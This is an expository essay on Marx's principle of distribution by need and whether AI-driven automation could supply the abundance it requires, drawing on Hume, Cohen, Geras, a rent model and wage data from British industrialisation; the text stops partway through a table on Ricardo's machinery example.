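# Marx's principle of distribution by need and the prospect of AI-driven abundance

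## What Marx's principle says and the conditions he attached to it

"From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" is a rule for sharing work and goods. People contribute what they can and receive what they need, regardless of how much they contribute. French socialists put the rule into roughly these words in the 1840s. Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist, wrote the best-known version in 1875, in critical notes on a party programme.

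Marx thought a society could adopt this rule, the needs principle for short, only in a late stage of communism, after several conditions had been met, including a great increase in production. If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could do most of the work that people now do for pay, production might rise far beyond anything Marx had in mind. Whether a society could then adopt the needs principle depends on what his other conditions were and whether he was right to require them.

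### Where the slogan came from

The slogan began as something close to its opposite. *From Each according to Ability; To Each according to Needs* (Bovens and Lutz, 2019) traces it to the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), a French social theorist. From 1829 they printed a motto on the front of their journal: "To each according to his capacity, to each capacity according to his works". The Saint-Simonians wanted to abolish inheritance, which gave wealth and position to idle nobles. The state, working through the banks, would give education and the means of production to people able to use them. They accepted unequal rewards. The able person should get the post, then money and standing in proportion to what he achieved in it.

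Étienne Cabet's 1840 novel describes Icaria, a communist country without rank or private property, and so without the problem of matching posts to talents. The cover of the 1845 edition states each person's duty to work "following his strengths" and right to live "following his needs". Bovens and Lutz found no earlier version of the complete slogan. Louis Blanc, a socialist politician, used variants of it in speeches in 1848 and published it in nearly Marx's words in 1849. The phrases come from the Bible. In the Book of Acts, the first Christians sell their possessions and share the proceeds "as any had need".

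Popular accounts sometimes confuse this history. In *On Karl Marx's Slogan "From Each According to their Ability"*, Badger credits the Saint-Simonians with "from each according to their ability, to each according to their work". Bovens and Lutz, who quote the French originals, find that pairing only in the Soviet constitution of 1936.

### The quarrel at Gotha

In May 1875 two German socialist parties met in Gotha to merge. One, the Eisenach party, was close to Marx, and the other followed Ferdinand Lassalle (1825–1864), who had looked to the existing state to bring in socialism. Marx, in London, read the draft programme and concluded that his friends had given in to the Lassalleans. "Every step of real movement is more important than a dozen programs," he told Wilhelm Bracke, an Eisenach leader, in the letter he sent with his *Marginal Notes*. He would have preferred an agreement on common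 action with no shared statement of principles. He also complained that outsiders, including the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, already held him responsible for everything the Eisenachers did.

Marx meant the notes for a handful of party leaders. His collaborator Friedrich Engels published them only in 1891, when the party was discussing its programme again. In his foreword, Engels admits he cut some sharp personal remarks. Marx's fullest account of how a communist society would distribute goods is therefore a few paragraphs of polemic that he never prepared for print, which partly explains why it leaves so much open.

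The draft promised workers the "undiminished" proceeds of their labour. Marx, in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, answered with a series of subtractions. Out of its total product a society must first replace the means of production it has used up, then set something aside for expansion, then build a reserve against accidents and natural disasters. What is left can go to consumption, but there are further claims on it:

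- the general costs of administration, which Marx expected to shrink;
- schools, health services and other provision for common needs, which he expected to grow;
- support for people who cannot work.

Individuals share only the remainder. Some of these funds are already distributed by need, since patients use a health service because they are ill, regardless of how much they have worked. Gilabert (2015) likewise observes in *The Socialist Principle "From Each According To Their Abilities"* that even the early phase of Marx's communism provides directly for basic needs, and that the later phase extends this to everything a person needs to flourish.

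For the remainder, Marx described what is now called the contribution principle. Each worker receives a certificate for the hours worked, less the deduction for the common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took the same number of hours to make. Marx conceded that this exchange of equal value for equal value follows the logic of the market, and he called it "bourgeois right" for that reason. But individuals in this society can own only consumer goods, so nobody can save up certificates and buy a factory.

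The *Gotha Program*, as adopted by the Socialist Workers' Party of Germany, went further on paper than Marx did. It promised each person a share "in proportion to his reasonable needs". The clause includes a universal obligation to work but does not mention abundance or a phase that must come first.

### An equal rule for unequal people

Marx objected that the contribution principle treats people only as workers. Suppose Anna and Bruno each work 40 hours a week, and society keeps ten of each person's hours for the common funds and gives each of them a certificate for the other 30. Anna lives alone, while Bruno supports two children. If a decent week's living for one person, adult or child, takes 20 hours of labour to produce, Anna can buy one and a half times that amount for herself, but Bruno can buy only half that amount for each person in his household. Anna is three times as well off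 as Bruno, even though they did equal work for equal pay.

Differences in ability widen the gap. If Anna is stronger and can manage 48 hours, the same rate of deduction leaves her with 36 hours' worth of goods, which Bruno cannot match however hard he tries. Marx wrote that the rule treats unequal ability as a "natural privilege". Gilabert reads this criticism as an early form of luck egalitarianism, the modern view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own.

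Now let better machines cut the labour that goes into a living, with both workers back at 40 hours.

| Hours of labour per living | Anna can buy (needs 1) | Bruno can buy (needs 3) | Total (needs 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

At 20 hours there is too little for everyone, and sharing by need would only spread the shortage. At 15 hours there is exactly enough, yet Bruno's children still go short because Anna has a living she does not need. The case for changing the rule is clearest here, because the shortage comes only from how goods are distributed. At ten hours even the contribution principle covers everyone, but only because each household has hours of work to certify. Someone whom a machine has replaced altogether would have to live from the common funds.

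Marx offered no remedy within the first phase. He wrote that right "would have to be unequal" to avoid such defects, but called them inevitable in a society that had only just left capitalism behind. Bovens and Lutz think Blanc did better. Blanc's social workshops would have set aside part of their revenue for the aged, the sick and the infirm, and could easily have extended this to payments for large families. But Marx could have made the same extension, since his own list of deductions includes a fund for people unable to work. A child allowance would do much to solve Bruno's problem without any higher phase of communism. The objection about ability is harder to answer, because a society that pays by the amount of work cannot stop paying the stronger worker more unless it gives up that rule.

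### The conditions for the higher phase

Marx named three changes that had to happen before a society could abandon the contribution principle. First, people must no longer be subjected to the division of labour, which gives mental work to some and physical work to others. Second, work must have become "life's prime want", something people would choose to do, as well as a means of living. Third, production must have grown, along with the all-round development of individuals, until the springs of common wealth "flow more abundantly". Marx called this stage the higher phase of communism.

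Marx did not explain why distribution by need depends on abundance. Bovens and Lutz suggest that abundance makes it possible to satisfy everyone's needs and gives people less cause to envy a neighbour who receives more. Gilabert adds that paying people by contribution at first gives them an incentive to produce, which helps create the wealth that later makes the incentive unnecessary. Blanc had instead wanted education to teach people the limits of their needs. This is a real alternative to abundance, because it can close the gap between needs and goods without machines.

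Abundant output is the condition that machines could most plainly supply, though Marx's readers disagree about how much of it he required. Machines could also help with the division of labour by taking over the repetitive jobs that tie a person to one movement or one counter for life. But subordination is a relation between people, and a firm can automate its warehouse and leave the chain of command unchanged.

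Marx's principle also depends on people wanting to work. Machines can remove the drudgery that makes people hate their jobs, but they cannot make anyone want to be useful to strangers, and if they do everything, they may leave little useful to do. This is a problem for anyone who expects automation to deliver Marx's higher phase of communism. Kandiyali (2024), in *What makes communism possible?*, argues that people in Marx's communism realise themselves by providing the goods and services that others need for their own self-realisation. On his reading, communism depends largely on that motive and needs only reasonably high production, whereas the philosopher G. A. Cohen had read Marx as relying on limitless abundance. If Kandiyali is right, a machine that took over all the providing would raise output but remove part of what was supposed to hold the society together.

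Marx also took common ownership for granted, so it is not one of the three conditions. He thought it a mistake to put the main stress on distribution, arguing that who gets the consumer goods follows from who holds the means of production. Because capitalists and landowners hold them now and workers own only their capacity to work, the present pattern of incomes results "automatically", and no invention changes that by itself.

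### Machines and free time

Marx had set down his most ambitious thoughts about machinery much earlier, in the notebooks of 1857–8 known as the *Grundrisse*. He wrote that as industry develops, output comes to depend less on hours of labour and more on science and its application, until the worker stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator". Once direct labour stops being the main source of wealth, he argued, labour time can no longer measure it, and the better measure is disposable time, the hours people have to themselves. He quoted with approval an anonymous 1821 pamphlet that called a nation truly wealthy when its people worked six hours a day instead of twelve.

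Marx did not think people would automatically get those hours. He divided the working day into necessary labour, in which workers produce the equivalent of what they live on, and surplus labour, whose product goes to the owner. If a machine cut the necessary part of a twelve-hour day from nine hours to three, the day could shrink to six hours and still leave the owner three hours of surplus labour. If the day stayed at twelve hours, the surplus would triple to nine. Marx expected owners to press for the longer day. He wrote that capital creates free time "despite itself" and then converts it into more surplus labour. He also claimed that the most developed machinery, besides displacing some workers, made people work longer than they had with the simplest tools. He thought free time would grow for everyone only when workers controlled their own surplus labour.

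These pages may not be a reliable guide to Marx's views. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, finds them too narrowly focused on machinery and out of step with the main line of Marx's thought. But the idea about free time recurs in the passage on the "realm of freedom" in *Capital*, volume 3, where Marx held that freedom in the full sense begins only where work dictated by necessity ends. He thought that within production, people can at most regulate their dealings with nature together, rationally, with the least effort and under conditions worthy of human beings. Beyond production, they can develop their powers for their own sake, and the basic prerequisite for this is a shorter working day.

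This is hard to reconcile with Marx's description of work as "life's prime want". Kandiyali (2014), in *Freedom and Necessity in Marx's Account of Communism*, describes a "standard story" in which Marx, as he aged, gave up on fulfilment in labour and came to locate freedom in leisure. The dates don't fit that story well. Marx drafted the *Capital* passage in the 1860s, after he had already insisted in the *Grundrisse* that labour "cannot become play", and he wrote the hopeful line about work last, in 1875. He probably held both views, that people could come to want to work and that they would still need time away from it. Which view is emphasised matters a good deal for automation, because a machine that ended all necessary work would complete the realm of freedom but also abolish much of the activity in which, on Kandiyali's reading, people under communism find fulfilment.

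Marx expected necessary work to continue. He wrote that people must wrestle with nature "under all possible modes of production" and that their wants grow along with their powers. Full automation, a state in which machines can do every economically valuable task without human work, therefore goes beyond anything in these texts. Marx's watchman still works, but under full automation a machine could do the watching too. People might go on working, but no product would depend on their work.

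To follow what happens to incomes on the way there, economists divide them between workers and owners. The full chapter in *Capital*, volume 3, splits the year's new value into wages for workers, profit for capitalists and rent for landowners. The modern version usually has two parts: the labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital, generally including land. If a country's income is 100 and 60 of that is pay, the labour share is 60 per cent and the capital share 40. Marx's certificates distribute goods by hours worked, so they could not be used in a fully automated economy, where there would be no hours to count. If he was right that distribution follows ownership, the product would go to whoever owned the machines.

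## How much plenty the principle requires, and what would stay scarce

Marx wanted the springs of wealth to flow "more abundantly" before a society distributed by need, but he never said how much would be enough. Some readers take him to mean unlimited plenty, in which everyone can take what they want without leaving less for anyone else. Others think he required only sufficient plenty, in which output covers everyone's needs, though not everyone's wants. Continuations, an investor's blog, makes a similar distinction in the current debate about AI and describes wants as a "potentially unlimited set".

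Under unlimited plenty, nobody has to share anything out, and "to each according to his needs" simply describes how people live. Under sufficient plenty, one person could still take so much that another went short, so the principle is a rule people have to follow.

### Plenty that would make justice unnecessary

In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a world where nature supplies whatever anyone could want and nobody has to work. People there would never think of property, because anyone who lost something could pick up another just as good. Hume thought people already leave air and water in common for this reason, and land too in fertile country with few inhabitants. Where land is plentiful and water is hard to find, they may own the water but not the land.

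In Hume's account, therefore, goods can become plentiful one at a time, and a society could stop rationing bread while it still needed rules about wells. Hume also had to assume away competition over dress as well as hunger. In his imagined world, everyone's natural beauty surpasses any ornament, so nobody wants to dress better than the neighbours.

Hume thought generosity could have the same effect as abundance. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, they would share freely even if goods were as scarce as they are now, as close families nearly do. Justice is useful in the ordinary situation between these extremes. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) built on this idea, calling moderate scarcity and limited altruism the "circumstances of justice". According to Kandiyali and O'Neill (2025), in *We Cease to be Mere Fragments*, Rawls read Marx's higher phase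 as a society that had left those circumstances behind, and disliked it even as an ideal. He thought that people who never had to consider anyone else's claims would lose their sense of justice, and with it part of their understanding of other people. That seems overstated, because people with all the goods they wanted would still make promises, bring up children and wrong one another in ways unrelated to goods.

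Rawls took this reading of Marx from G. A. Cohen, whose lecture *Equality* traces Marx's optimism about production to his pessimism about people. Marx expected anything short of complete abundance to bring back the struggle for necessities and "all the old filthy business", so he had to believe that complete abundance was coming. Cohen called this a "technological fix" and thought the planet had too few resources for it. He demanded equality because abundance was not coming, whereas Marxists had predicted that abundance would bring equality about. While an economy grows, poor people can become better off without catching up with the rich, which makes inequality easier to tolerate. Once average consumption has to fall, they can no longer hope to become better off in this way.

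Cohen was certain that humanity as a whole could not reach Western living standards with the fuels and materials the West had used. He also believed, with less certainty, that no new means could supply the same goods and services. People who expect AI to bring abundance reject the second claim, and ecological limits alone may not prove them wrong.

In *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), the economist Alec Nove (1915–1994) defined abundance more exactly, as enough to meet requirements at zero price, "leaving no reasonable person dissatisfied", at least for reproducible goods. He objected that this would abolish opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up to have something else. Assuming such abundance therefore removes the economic problems of socialism by definition. He thought no real society could rely on it. A socialist web page, *Abundance is Feasible*, quotes his definition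 but, as its title indicates, rejects his conclusion.

The Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel disagreed. In *The Myth of Market Socialism*, he wrote that Nove's answer to whether Marx's socialism is feasible was a categorical no, and his own a categorical yes. Two years earlier, in *In Defence of Socialist Planning*, Mandel (1986) had argued that a reply to Nove should set aside the ultimate ideal and start from elements of the new society that are already growing. Nove's definition suits this approach because anyone can apply it to one good at a time. An online encyclopaedia meets it today, but a flat in central London does not. The flat also shows how much Nove's exception for goods that nobody can reproduce leaves out.

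### A rule for sharing limited goods

In 1985, the political theorist Norman Geras argued that it was a mistake to attribute the idea of unlimited abundance to Marx. He considered three meanings of abundance. The first is enough for bare subsistence, but Marx expected needs to expand and cared about people developing their abilities. The second is enough for anything people might feel they need, which Geras thought absurd. A rich society can give one person a violin and another a racing bicycle, but it can't give someone Australia to wander around in undisturbed. The remaining meaning is enough for reasonable needs, by some standard that may be generous but has a limit.

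Geras argued that defenders of unlimited plenty only move the difficulty if they answer that Marx wrote of needs and that nobody needs Australia, because people must still decide which of their desires count as needs. He did not think Marx wanted a state to impose the answer, or that everyone's needs would happen to fit together. That left social norms that people discuss and more or less willingly accept. On this account, the needs principle is a standard of distributive justice that people need because goods are limited.

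Cohen had once been close to this view. Kandiyali and O'Neill point out that in his 1978 book on Marx he described the promise of abundance as "a sufficiency produced with a minimum of unpleasant exertion".

Leaving aside what Marx assumed, Gilabert defends what he calls the Abilities/Needs Principle for societies where scarcity and conflicts of interest persist. If Anna and Bruno's work produces only enough for three people to live on, but four must share it, the principle gives each person three quarters of what they need. Fairness may require spreading the shortage evenly in this way, although critics object to it.

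Equal fractions work only for things that can be divided. If four patients need three hospital beds, someone has to set priorities, and "according to needs" is not enough to determine them (a later section covers how health services do this). Heller (1987) says in *Beyond Justice* that a society can recognise all human needs equally but cannot satisfy them all at once under relative scarcity. Gilabert's account of needs makes the problem harder because it includes whatever people require to develop and use their valuable capabilities, sets no fixed ceiling, and aims for the highest level of satisfaction feasible at a given time. If needs grow along with the means of meeting them, the amount that counts as enough keeps rising. Gilabert wants democratic deliberation to settle what counts as a need, and fairly notes that every egalitarian theory has to answer the same question.

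The market-minded objection is about incentives, and Hume stated it well. He granted that nature's gifts, equally divided and improved by industry, would give everyone the necessities and even most of the comforts of life, and that a rich man's vanity often costs more than bread for many families. So he thought there could be enough for everyone in 1751, but he still opposed equal division, because differences in skill and effort would immediately make the shares unequal again. To restore equality, the authorities would have to inspect everyone constantly, and they would discourage the industry that produced the goods.

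Automation weakens part of this argument. If machines produce the goods, output depends less on rewarding people for effort, though people would still need a reason to build better machines. The worry about inspection remains, since officials would still have to judge who needed what. Kandiyali thinks Marx's communism depends mainly on people's wish to provide for others, which is closer to Hume's generosity than to his abundance. Kandiyali and O'Neill admit that hoping for such a wish is utopian, and no increase in production would bring it about.

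### Musk's age of abundance

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the most prominent modern believer in something like unlimited plenty. In September 2026 he told the state-owned China Media Group that he expected "universal high income" and that "it's not clear to me that money will even matter". *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports that he expects humanoid robots to produce more than people could consume and to take on childcare, teaching and care for elderly parents, and that anyone who wanted a castle could have robots build one. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he said at the White House a few days later that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room had at the time.

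These predictions do not fit together well, because nobody would need a high income if money stopped mattering. Kanchwala notes that Musk has used the phrase "universal high income" since 2023 without explaining how it differs from universal basic income. A charitable reading is that everyone could afford far more machine-made goods, and that money would matter less in getting them.

Both articles also give reasons to doubt the timing. Fore observes that Musk keeps pushing back the date, and Kanchwala cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will lift the economy by only about 1 per cent by 2035. Neither point refutes Musk, because his prediction could still come true late, and Acemoglu's estimate doesn't cover the years after 2035.

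The castle is a more serious problem. Suppose every household of four wants one, with ten hectares of grounds. Eight billion people would need two billion castles and 20 billion hectares, but the Earth has only about 15 billion hectares of land, including Antarctica and the deserts. Musk's castle runs into the same difficulty as Geras's Australia, however many robots there are.

### What machines cannot readily multiply

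The owner of something whose supply is hard to increase can collect a scarcity rent, which is income from the shortage rather than from work. Land is the clearest case. Machines can build upwards, drain marshes and shorten journeys, but only so many homes can stand within a short walk of the same beach. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) also lists energy connections, human attention and specialised computing capacity among the things whose supply is fixed or slow to adjust.

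Energy is on the list for a different reason from land. Robots could build power stations, and factories to make the parts for more of them, but sites, materials and grid connections are in short supply. That shortage could ease over time.

Human attention has a harder limit. If people are awake for 16 hours a day, they can on average receive no more than 16 hours a day of another person's undivided attention, because someone else has to give each of those hours. Kandiyali objects to Cohen that even limitless goods would leave an enormous amount of work looking after the young, the old and the ill. Musk expects robots to do that work, and they may well be able to lift, wash and teach. But no robot can meet the need of a father who wants his daughter to visit him.

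In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for things whose value to one person depends on how much other people have. Examples include the quietest street in a town and a degree that only a tenth of applicants can get. An advantage disappears when everyone has it, so robots could double the number of university places but could not increase the share of graduates who rank in the top tenth.

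Positional goods make unlimited plenty impossible unless people stop wanting to be ahead of each other. They are less of an obstacle to sufficient plenty, because being first is hardly a need. People can also gain status in many different pursuits, so the best gardener and the best chess player in a town need not envy each other. Sufficient plenty is harder to reach when a positional good also meets a need, as when everyone bids for the homes near good schools or jobs.

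### Why a price near zero does not establish plenty

Song asks what happens to the price of scarce things when automation makes everything else cheap. The model has three goods. The first is an automated good that machines can produce in any quantity. The second is in fixed supply and can represent land. The third is a general resource that people can either consume directly or feed into the machines, and it serves as the unit of account.

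One unit of the resource makes *A* units of the automated good, so automation means a rising *A*. Competition pushes the good's price, *q*, down to its cost, which is 1/*A*. If people buy a quantity *X*, they use up *qX* of the resource. Out of a total stock *M*, that leaves *M* − *qX* to consume directly. Song assumes that people spend on land a fixed multiple of what they spend on this direct consumption. The multiple is β/γ, where β and γ measure how much people care about land and about the general resource. Total rent is therefore

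rent = (β/γ) × (*M* − *qX*).

In an example with a stock of 100, people care equally about land and the resource, so the multiple is one. At first they spend 40 on automated goods. Then *A* rises tenfold and the price falls by 90 per cent.

| Automated goods people buy | Spending on them | Resource left over | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quantity, old price | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 times as much, new price | 20 | 80 | 80 |
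| 10 times as much, new price | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 times as much, new price | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The price is the same in the last three rows, but rent rises, stays the same or falls depending on how much more people buy. So a marginal cost near zero (one more unit costs almost nothing to make) does not prove that there is plenty, because people may want so much more that the machines use as many resources as before. Song calls the automated sector abundant only if total spending on it, *qX*, shrinks towards zero.

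But when people spend less on automated goods, they have more left to bid for land. In this model, abundance in the automated sector drives rent up to its limit, which is 100 in the example.

Which row applies depends on how quickly the value of another unit of the automated good falls as people get more of it. If doubling someone's supply halves that value, spending and rent do not change. If the value drops by more than half, people buy less than ten times as much when the price falls by 90 per cent, and rent rises. If it drops by less than half, they buy more than ten times as much, and rent falls. Most people can use only so many shirts or washing machines, so rent looks likely to rise for ordinary household goods. Computing may be different, since people keep finding new uses for it.

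A fixed supply does not guarantee a lasting rent. In one of Song's simulations, computing capacity is one of several inputs and demand for the final product is fixed. As productivity improves, each computer does more and the rent on computing falls from 64.28 to almost nothing. In another, capacity caps output, people always want more than the cap allows, and the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53.

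Song also works out who gets to use the land. With β and γ equal, each person's share of land use is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of the purchasing power left after buying automated goods. Someone who owns no land but has 1 per cent of that purchasing power gets the use of 0.5 per cent of the land. Everyone could be rich in machine-made goods while access to land stayed very unequal. Giving everyone an equal plot can increase inequality if the people who own land are the ones with little money.

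Contrary to Musk's suggestion, money would still be useful in this economy, because people need some way to settle who gets the land. Song considers replacing money with points that nobody can sell. Equal points would give everyone equal access, but if land matters more to some people than to others, allotting points in proportion to how much it matters to each person produces the greatest total benefit. That is close to the needs principle, applied to the one good still scarce. It also has the principle's familiar weakness, which is that people have a reason to exaggerate their needs to get more points.

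These results describe an imagined economy, and Song lists the main simplifications. Monopolists could keep prices well above cost. Higher rents could lead people to build more homes or move away, and competition for status could make everyone worse off in ways the model ignores. Economists can still check the central prediction that, where supply is fixed, rent should move in the opposite direction to total spending on automated goods.

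### A household budget

A hypothetical household rents a flat and spends its whole monthly income of 3,000. Manufactured goods then fall in price by 90 per cent, while the household's income stays the same and it keeps buying the same things.

| Monthly cost | Before | After, rent up 50% | After, rent doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Rent | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
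| Food, energy and care | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,790 | 3,390 |
| Left over | 0 | 210 | −390 |

Cheaper goods save the household 810 a month. If rent rises by half, the household keeps 210 of that. If rent rises by more than 67.5 per cent, the landlord receives more than the whole saving, and if rent doubles, the household can no longer afford the life it had before. Automating manufacturing further would hardly help, because making the goods free would save only another 90 a month.

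In Song's model, a typical tenant would not end up in the last column, because rent rises only in step with what people have left after buying automated goods. The danger is greater for a household that bought few manufactured goods, since it saves little when their prices fall, while richer neighbours bid for the same flats. It is greater still if automation also cuts the household's wages.

The flat, the goods and the care exist in every column, so by the physical measure there is enough for this household's needs even when the household is 390 short. The landlord collects the rent increase, and a neighbour who owns an identical flat outright pays none of it.

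## British industrialisation: who gained from the machines, and when

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent by 1811–13.

The gains from cheap yarn could be shared in different ways. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to Parliament that the poor had the jennies, small machines that a family could work at home, while the rich generally had the patent machines used in factories. Britain is a good place to test Marx's claim that incomes depend on ownership, because enough records survive to estimate how wages and profits changed, though historians still disagree about the results.

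### Engels' pause

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels wrote that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named the preceding decades after Engels and thought he was largely right about them. Allen compared output per worker with the real wage, or pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy.

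| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Workers fared worst from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year but the average real wage did not grow. Owners of capital gained most. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent in the mid-nineteenth, while the labour share fell from about 60 per cent to about half. The yearly return on capital roughly doubled, from near 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

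Allen explains both the pause and its end through saving. New technology allowed each worker to produce more, but only if there were enough mills, machines, canals and houses. Employers could not easily replace capital with workers, or workers with capital. Allen estimates that if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. Capital therefore ran short, and its owners could earn more from it.

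Someone had to pay for the additional capital. Household budgets indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so the money came from landlords, who saved 13.8 per cent of their income, and capitalists, who saved 19.6 per cent:

national saving rate = 0.138 × landlords' share of income + 0.196 × capitalists' share of income.

If capitalists and landlords each receive 20 per cent of national income, the country saves 6.7 per cent. If the capitalists' share rises to 40 per cent and the landlords' falls to 10, it saves 9.2 per cent. Higher profits thus paid for faster investment. By mid-century the country had enough capital for its new technology, and after that wages rose with output.

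Allen set his model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which counts in its favour. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause in wage growth almost disappeared, because the country had fewer new workers to house and equip. But wages rose after 1860 even though population grew just as fast.

Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with output earlier, because income had to shift towards owners before they would save enough. That is true only if owners do the saving. Capitalists also invested only about a fifth of their income, so shifting income to them was an inefficient way to fund investment. A government that taxed profits and invested the proceeds could in principle have built the same mills with less inequality, although no British government of the time would have tried.

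### The dispute over wages and bread

The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from the historian Charles Feinstein. Others, including Gregory Clark and the team of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, have since found much larger gains. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts compares their results and points out that Allen's own price index gives a rise of 18 per cent.

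| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output per worker rose by 38 per cent over the same years, on the newer estimates that Crafts uses. Wages fell well behind output on Feinstein's or Allen's estimates, nearly kept up on Humphries and Weisdorf's, and rose faster than output on Clark's. Allen replies that even in Clark's estimates, wages stop rising for part of the period.

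Feinstein and Clark have similar figures for money wages, so most of their disagreement is about prices, above all the price of bread. Clark estimated it from the price of wheat because he suspected bakers were selling worse loaves. Allen used the recorded price of a standard loaf whose quality was fixed by law. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, noting that Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse, and on this point they seem right. The choice makes little difference before 1815, when all three series show stagnant wages. But between 1815 and 1851, real wages rise by 21 per cent in Feinstein's series, 25 per cent in Allen's and 51 per cent in Clark's.

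Crafts accepts Allen's wage figures but doubts that capitalists took the difference. Suppose a mill worker earns 10 shillings a week and spends it all on bread. She makes 20 yards of cloth, which sell for a shilling each. With a better machine she makes 40 yards, but the price halves to sixpence, so the cloth still brings in 20 shillings. She still receives half of that, and her pay buys no more bread than before, even though her output has doubled. The gains go to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

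Something like this happened to Britain as its exports became cheaper. Crafts therefore measures the labour share by adjusting wages for the prices of what the country produced, and he finds no long decline. The share was 61 per cent in 1770, 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income while landowners' share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent, which Crafts describes as a transfer from the old rich to the new.

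If he is right, Engels was wrong about where the money came from. But for a principle about needs, what workers could buy matters more than their share of income, since workers can go hungry on a labour share of 60 per cent if bread is expensive. Even in Crafts's figures, workers' purchasing power rose by only 27 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Most of the gap had closed by 1850.

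The optimists' best argument is that workers would have been much poorer without industrialisation. Population growth roughly tripled, to 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates that in the earlier economy, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they rose, though only by about 12 per cent.

### The handloom weavers and the Luddites

National averages don't show what happened to particular trades. When machines made yarn cheap, weavers, who still worked on handlooms at home, suddenly had far more of it to weave. Some earned 40 shillings for a four-day week in the 1780s and 1790s. The trade was easy to learn and cost little to enter, so many former spinners took it up. The following figures are from Acemoglu and Johnson, with pay in old pence (12 to a shilling).

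| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | no figure | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 75d (in 1830) | 187,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | no figure | 331,000 |

Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814. By 1833 it could earn only 12, and more than four of those went on rent, loom repairs and similar costs. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee that a weaver's weekly earnings had bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in the early 1820s.

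The power loom, which did the weaver's job in a factory, can't explain the whole decline in weavers' pay, though Acemoglu and Johnson blame it. Rates for weaving muslin in Bolton were already falling after 1800, but Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Cheap yarn had made weaving attractive, and too many people had taken it up. The number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. The power loom then destroyed the trade, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

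By 1820 weavers could have earned more in a factory, but few moved, and historians disagree about why. Some weavers valued their independence. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, described families who talked and sang as they worked around the loom together, and who chose when to eat. In factories, the owners set the hours, and they preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. There were also too few factory jobs. Factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, far fewer than the number of weavers who might have wanted to leave.

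The Luddites were the most famous opponents of the new machinery. The first were stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire, who began breaking knitting frames in 1811. They had used such frames all their working lives, and they demanded that employers pay the customary rates, stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and stop using wide frames to make cheap stockings out of cut and stitched cloth. In Yorkshire, the croppers who finished woollen cloth did want to be rid of the machines that replaced their skill, and in 1812 crowds in Lancashire attacked power-loom mills. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

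Weavers also tried peaceful means, asking for a legal minimum wage, which Parliament refused in 1808. Fewer than one in ten men could vote, and the law banned workers from organising to raise their pay. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' wages, gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. Troops broke up the meeting by force.

### Ricardo changes his mind

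David Ricardo (1772–1823), the leading British economist of the time, had entered Parliament that year. He told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his main book, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he admitted that he had been wrong, and that workers who thought machines often harmed them were not prejudiced or mistaken.

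His example is a capitalist who produces food and other necessities. The capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of the workers build a machine.

| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
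| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

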